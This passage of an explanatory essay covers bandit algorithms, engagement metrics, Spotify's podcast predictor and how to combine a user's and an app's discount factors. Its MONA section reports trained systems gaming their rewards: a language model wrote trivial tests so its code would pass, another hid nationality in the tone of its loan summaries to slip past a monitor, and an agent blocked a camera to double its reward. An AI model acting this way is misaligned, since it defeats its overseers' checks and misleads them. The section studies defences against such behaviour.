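Engagement can mislead even without moreishness, for example if a platform replaces a short, excellent instructional video with a long series of mediocre ones. If p = 0, two items worth 4 each give a net value of 6, while four items worth 2 each give 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value.

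Maximising engagement therefore works reasonably well if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, item values stay within 0.05 of 2, and a visit with the best content lasts four items. Their bound then limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 0.5, out of a best possible net value of about 4.

A platform could survey users to find out whether these conditions hold. If users say they wanted four items and the records show five, the extra item implies p = 0.5. The platform could also ask how satisfied users were after visits of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction that rises with visit length but falls for the longest visits suggests that the content is valuable but moreish. Minimising unwanted time would be the wrong goal, however, because a platform could achieve it by having no visitors. Some content is also both more moreish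 and more valuable, and in that case making a feed slightly more moreish can benefit the user.

### Predicting a slow reward from its first days

Even a platform with a better measure than clicks has to wait for the results. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to. One measure of this is how many days a person listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. An algorithm that waits for the full count learns nothing about a new podcast for two months. Using an early substitute, such as whether the listener returns the next day, lets it learn quickly, but it may then favour the wrong podcasts.

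*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by predicting the 60-day result from the data so far. The method first uses complete listening records from older podcasts to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on the other days. For a new podcast, the algorithm starts with a probability distribution over average listening on each of the 60 days. Each day's data updates the whole distribution, including the days that haven't happened yet. The algorithm then uses Thompson sampling on the 60-day totals to choose what to recommend.

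Suppose podcasts' average listening in their first week has a correlation of 0.8 with their average over 60 days. If a new podcast's first week is one standard deviation above average, the best prediction for its 60-day result is 0.8 standard deviations above average. With enough listeners, the first week's data reduces the uncertainty about the 60-day result to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of what it was. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on regret that shrinks in the same proportion, apart from a small rounding term. Before any 60-day results have arrived, the bound in this example would be 40% lower than for an algorithm that ignored the early days.

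They tested the method in simulations with real listening records from 200 podcasts. An algorithm that relied on next-day returns kept losing reward. One that waited for the full results did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The predictive algorithm did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that received all 60 days of results immediately. In another simulation, 60 podcasts were available at a time, and a new one replaced the oldest every day. Waiting was no better there than using next-day returns, and the predictive algorithm had less than half the regret of either.

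The predictive algorithm depended on records from past podcasts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimates from those records with an uninformative starting point, it did no better than an algorithm that waited for the long-run outcome. Early listening is useful only if the algorithm already has estimates of what that listening predicts, so the method may fail for a new kind of content whose audience behaves differently.

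Spotify also ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions of the system ranked podcasts by the chance that a user would try one, multiplied by the number of days they would then be expected to listen. The control version estimated those days only from people who had discovered a podcast at least 60 days earlier, while the new version also used recent, incomplete records. The table gives the change for each time a recommendation appeared on someone's screen:

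| Measure | Recently released podcasts | All podcasts on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| People trying a podcast | Almost 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Both versions had the same 60-day goal, so these gains show the benefit of learning sooner. The experiment did not test the benefit of replacing clicks with a longer-term goal, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier Spotify research for that comparison. The tested version also did no deliberate exploration, so the experiment supports the prediction method but not the complete bandit algorithm.

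Sixty days of listening is still a measure of engagement, but it should be a better guide than the length of a single visit, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the user's forward-looking self decides whether to come back. However, she comes back whenever a visit is worth anything to her. With p = 0.75, she keeps returning even though each visit is worth only a quarter of what it would be without the moreishness.

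### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted judge

Training a system on long-run results is riskier when the system can influence how people measure those results. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately make the learner short-sighted and have an overseer consider the long-run effects of its actions. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is for reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward. Unlike in a standard bandit, the system's actions can change the situation it faces next.

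Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total of present and future rewards. MONA sets γ = 0 and adds a second reward for each action:

score = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. In the two-arm example, an overseer with a discount factor of 0.9 would give the trial an approval of 0.63, the value of its later gains. The unknown arm would then score 0.73 and the safe arm 0.3, so the myopic learner would explore. A less patient overseer, with a discount factor of 0.5, would add only 0.07, and the learner would stay with the safe arm.

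MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where a model earns a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. A separate model rewarded the tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the language model learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the task. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on proper tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code. It gained nothing from making the tests easy, because the benefit would have come only in the next step.

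In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

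The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its wording. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused them.

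A third experiment varied how far ahead the agent planned. A simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw the box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in two and earn twice the intended reward. With MONA it delivered one box, while agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the overseer's approval was made less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably. Some intermediate planning horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera, so a designer can let the agent plan somewhat further ahead to depend less on the overseer, at the expense of some protection.

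The protection depends on the overseer forecasting results instead of observing them. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and based the approval on its decision. The learner again hid nationality in its summaries, because this improved the copy's decisions and so raised the learner's approval. The podcast algorithm differs from the protected setup in a major way, because it learns from observed results. Observed results are valuable when the learner can't manipulate them, but in the loan task they rewarded the learner for hiding nationality.

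MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. A system could also flatter the overseer, or make a bad action look good when the overseer evaluates it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They note that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks during training but doesn't guarantee that a system will never attempt one.

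The main drawback is that the learner has no incentive to follow good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The same can happen in the two-arm example. If a patient overseer wrongly puts the chance that the unknown arm is good at 2%, its approval for that arm falls to about 0.13. Even with the true expected reward of 0.1 added, the unknown arm then scores less than the safe arm, so the learner never discovers the overseer's mistake.

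The overseers in these experiments were language models or calculated scores, so the results do not show how well people would judge the long-run value of actions. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

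## Whose patience should decide?

In the two-arm example, a MONA learner explores or not depending on its overseer's discount factor, which someone has to choose. When an app and a driver disagree, that choice determines which objective the system serves.

### When a short view is a reason and when it is a mistake

A visitor making her last trip won't be able to use what she learns, so she is right to refuse the unknown road, however patient she is. If the app sends her to explore anyway, she risks a worse trip to gather information that will help only other people.

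A patient who needs this treatment to work is in a similar position but has more to lose. Slivkins describes the medical trials that motivated the first bandit problems as "ethical", designed to produce useful data while minimising harm to patients. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964, last revised in 2024) goes further, stating that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants.

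A shopper who waits for other people's reviews benefits from exploration, and if everyone waited there would be no reviews. She has a stronger complaint if she does more than her share of the testing. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show that minimising total regret can cause this. Suppose a new product is worse than what two groups of shoppers already buy, by 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Alone, the first group would need 400 tests to find this out and the second only 100, because a larger difference is easier to detect. If they share results, 400 tests are enough for both, and total regret is lowest when the first group does all of them. The first group then loses 40, as much as it would have alone, while the second loses nothing.

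Only the person who keeps postponing what she wants is making a mistake by her own standards. The naive present-biased driver would rather explore today than never, but she keeps putting it off and never explores. Parfit (1984) quotes Hume describing the same pattern. When a choice is a year away, Hume always resolves to choose the greater good, but when the time comes "a new inclination to the present good springs up".

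### Deferring to her or correcting her

The driver with γ = 0.5 is harder to classify. She will return, she knows the odds, and she doesn't change her mind from one day to the next.

The case for deferring to her is that she makes the trip and her refusal is best by her own weights. Economists usually accept any constant discount factor as a matter of taste and criticise only discounting that changes with delay. Callender (2018) argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that discounting that changes with delay is often rational too. Greene replies in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that such arguments help only someone who already accepts discounting. Time-neutralists think it is irrational to care less about a reward merely because it comes later, so for them the right γ is 1.

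On Greene's view the driver would be irrational, but that alone wouldn't give an app the right to overrule her. It also seems unlikely that γ = 0.5 reflects her taste. If a round is a day, a reward a month away has about a billionth of its full weight, and hardly anyone cares that little about next month. Even with the app's γ of 0.9, the reward has only 4% of its full weight. These values of γ make more sense as the chance that she will still be making the trip the next day. If so, she is much like the visitor, and the app should defer to her if her estimate is right and tell her if it is wrong.

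The case for correcting her is that, on any later day, she would be glad the trial had already happened. A trial today raises her expected reward from 0.30 to 0.37 in every later round. Over 1,000 rounds, she is worse off on the first day but benefits on the other 999.

But on each of those later days she would still refuse to make the trial herself. She would be glad that an earlier self had made it, much as the shopper is glad of other people's reviews, so her later gratitude doesn't show that she approves of making trials herself. An app that corrects her also has to be sure that she is impatient, not cautious or better informed, and it often can't tell from her choices alone.

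### Adding the two objectives

An obvious compromise is to add the two objectives with equal weights. A reward t rounds away then has a weight of

(0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2,

which is 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.43 and 0.36 for the first five rounds. Each weight is a larger fraction of the one before it: 0.70, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84. This joint discount factor rises towards 0.9 because the driver's part of the sum fades first. The joint objective is therefore present-biased, although neither party is.

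*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example of a couple whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. When their values are added together, 10 today is worth more than 15 tomorrow (20 versus 19.5). If both rewards come a day later, the larger one is worth more (13.35 versus 13).

In the two-arm example, this bias prevents exploration altogether. The table gives each party's gain compared with always taking the safe road:

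| Plan | App (γ = 0.9) | Driver (γ = 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore now | 0.430 | −0.130 | 0.300 |
| Explore next round | 0.387 | −0.065 | 0.322 |
| Explore in two rounds | 0.348 | −0.033 | 0.316 |
| Never explore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to wait one round, so a system that maximises the sum keeps postponing the trial, like the naive present-biased driver. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that postpones work in the same way when it combines work and play. Play gives 0.5 a step at γ = 0.5, and work gives 0.3 at γ = 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, but the agent makes the same plan at every step and so plays forever, which is worth 1.00.

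Averaging the discount factors instead would give the system a constant γ of 0.7 and remove the inconsistency, but the system might then reject plans that both parties like. Suppose a change of route saves 12 minutes today, loses 35 tomorrow and saves 25 the day after. The change is worth 0.75 minutes at both γ = 0.5 (12 − 17.5 + 6.25) and γ = 0.9 (12 − 31.5 + 20.25), but −0.25 minutes at γ = 0.7 (12 − 24.5 + 12.25).

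Jackson and Yariv prove that if the parties have different discount factors, a joint objective that respects unanimous preferences and ranks plans the same way whenever they begin must follow one party's objective and ignore the other's. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that joint preferences that respect unanimity, do not depend on the past and stay consistent can be the same at every date only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

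Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose between payment plans for others. Tokens of three colours stood for three dates, and each recipient's exchange rates for the tokens reflected an assigned discount factor. About three quarters of the choosers were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

### What a consistent compromise has to remember

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that these experiments never asked anyone to reconsider a plan partway through. The choices showed that people treat near and distant dates differently, but not that they would abandon their plans.

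They make a similar point about the theorem, which assumes that the two parties' relative weights stay the same no matter when the system decides. A compromise can be consistent if the system instead updates the weights after each round, multiplying each party's weight by that party's own discount factor. Pitis derives the same rule and shows that an agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective.

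In the two-arm example, the weights after the first round are 0.9 for the app and 0.5 for the driver. Exploring at once is now worth 0.9 × 0.430 − 0.5 × 0.130 = 0.322, and waiting another round is worth 0.316, so the system explores in round 2 as planned.

But the driver's share of the total weight falls from 50% in round 1 to 5% in round 6 and 0.3% in round 11, so if another unknown road opens then, the app effectively decides alone.

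Millner and Heal defend weights that change over time with a story about twins who inherit money at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. Using the original weights again later, the planner would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. Changing weights avoid this because using them is equivalent to counting everything each twin has enjoyed since the inheritance.

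The twins can divide their money, but the driver and the app share a single series of trips, and the review *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* treats private and common consumption as separate cases. Ada loses influence after years of getting what she wanted, while the driver's influence over later roads shrinks even though she gets just one round on the safe road before the trial. Millner and Heal find constant weights a more plausible description of decisions by successive groups of people, since each new group will apply its own preferences.

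Pitis suggests mixing the shrunken weight with the original in each round. If the app's weight stays at 1 and the mixture is 90% shrunken and 10% original, the driver's weight settles at 0.2 instead of falling towards zero. The system still explores in round 2, but it gives up some consistency so that the driver's preferences continue to count.

### The units decide whose patience counts

Giving the person and the algorithm equal weight can favour either choice, depending on what the system adds up. If it adds their discounted totals, exploring now has a joint value of 0.430 − 0.130 = 0.300, which favours exploring now over never exploring. If it first converts each total to an equivalent sure payoff per round, the joint value is 0.043 − 0.065 = −0.022, which favours the safe road.

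Converting totals to averages multiplies each total by 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for the app and 0.5 for the driver, so the driver's total gets five times as much weight relative to the app's. Jackson and Yariv note that adding unconverted totals effectively gives more weight to patient people. To block the trial, the driver's objective would need more than 77% of the weight if the system adds totals and more than 40% if it adds averages.

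The units also affect when the system explores. A system that adds averages still prefers exploring later to never exploring, and its best plan is to wait four rounds. With the changing weights, it would explore in round 5 instead of round 2.

Using totals makes a reward of 1 today count equally for both parties, while using averages makes a permanent reward of 1 per round count equally. The parties' preferences don't determine which comparison is fair, so a designer who picks one is also deciding how much each party's patience counts.

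### Bargaining instead of adding

The bargaining solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash avoids this choice of units. It selects the plan that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement, and both parties must gain. Doubling one party's units doubles the product for every plan, so the ranking stays the same.

In the two-arm example, the driver can insist on the safe road. Exploring makes her worse off, so she won't agree to it unless the app offers something in return, such as a payment. Adding a better road to explore can also make agreement possible. If a third road has an even chance of giving 0.5 every round, trying it gains the driver 0.05 and the app 0.85. If they also tried the long shot whenever the third road failed, the app's gain would rise by 23% to 1.04, but the driver's would fall by 65% to less than 0.02. The Nash solution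 picks the first of these two plans.

Baek and Farias use the same solution to divide the losses from exploration between groups. For the two groups of shoppers, the second group would do 50 of the 400 tests. The first group would lose 35 and the second 10, so both would lose less than if they learned separately. Their total loss would be 45, compared with 40 when the first group does all the tests and 60 when they learn separately.

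The weakness of bargaining is that it takes the starting point as given. If the app controls which routes the driver sees, and can therefore hide the safe road, the driver has much less to bargain with.

### A limit on what she can lose

A designer could instead let the algorithm explore freely within a limit on the person's losses. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) proposes a strict limit for people who each choose once. Each person's recommendation must have an expected reward, given the information the system has, at least as high as that of her default arm.

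This rules out the trial in the two-arm example. But if the system has already found a road that gives 0.5, it can recommend the unknown road half the time, because the average of 0.5 and 0.1 is still 0.3. In some problems with ten arms and rewards from 0 to 10, the best system without this guarantee earns more than six times as much. The limit suits visitors, but it is too strict for someone who returns, because it ignores everything she would gain later. It would rule out a trial that a patient driver wants.

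*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) instead requires the running total of expected rewards to stay at or above a fraction 1 − α of what the default arm would have given. With α = 0.1 and a safe payoff of 0.3, each safe trip earns 0.03 more than required. A trial that might give 0 needs 0.27 in reserve, so the app can explore after nine safe trips. The delay raises expected regret from 0.27 to 0.90, which is still tiny compared with 70 over 1,000 rounds. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version that applies the limit to each round separately, which would rule out this trial forever.

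Both limits count rewards without discounting, so neither measures the loss by the driver's own weights. A limit that did might allow the app to cost her at most a tenth of the 0.60 that the safe road is worth to her. An immediate trial costs her 0.13, more than twice the limit. But suppose the app makes the trial with probability 0.3 in each round until it happens. Her expected loss is then

0.3 × 0.13/(1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.06,

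and the app's expected gain is 0.3 × 0.43/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.35, about four fifths of what it would gain from an immediate trial. Her prospects are the same before each draw, so the limit holds every time. On the day the trial happens she still loses the full 0.13, and the app has to know her discount factor to set the probability.

### Asking her first

The app could also ask her to accept a set amount of exploration, such as one untested road in every 20 trips. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues write that the ethical questions about systems that experiment on their users are urgent because such systems affect transport and health.

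Operators have practical reasons not to ask users for consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learned, without asking, how to respond to abuse on a social network. Asking would have been a large engineering task, people might have behaved differently if they had known about the study, and those who agreed might not have been typical users. The study's reviewers decided that the network's terms of service were transparent enough.

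The last concern matters less for some bandits than for others. If only patient drivers agree to explore, the app can still learn how fast a road is, because the road is no faster for them than for anyone else. But it would learn less about which scenic route impatient drivers enjoy.

Agreement in advance also means less when it comes from an impatient person. Today, the driver with γ = 0.5 values avoiding a trial ten rounds away at only about 0.0001, so she would agree to it in return for almost nothing. When the trial arrived, she would value avoiding it at 0.13. Letting drivers cancel at the last minute would protect her, but the present-biased driver would then cancel too and keep postponing the trial.

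Requiring a day's notice to cancel a trial would distinguish the two drivers. The consistently impatient driver would cancel tomorrow's trial because she doesn't want it on any day, while the present-biased driver would let it stand because she wants to explore tomorrow, just not today.
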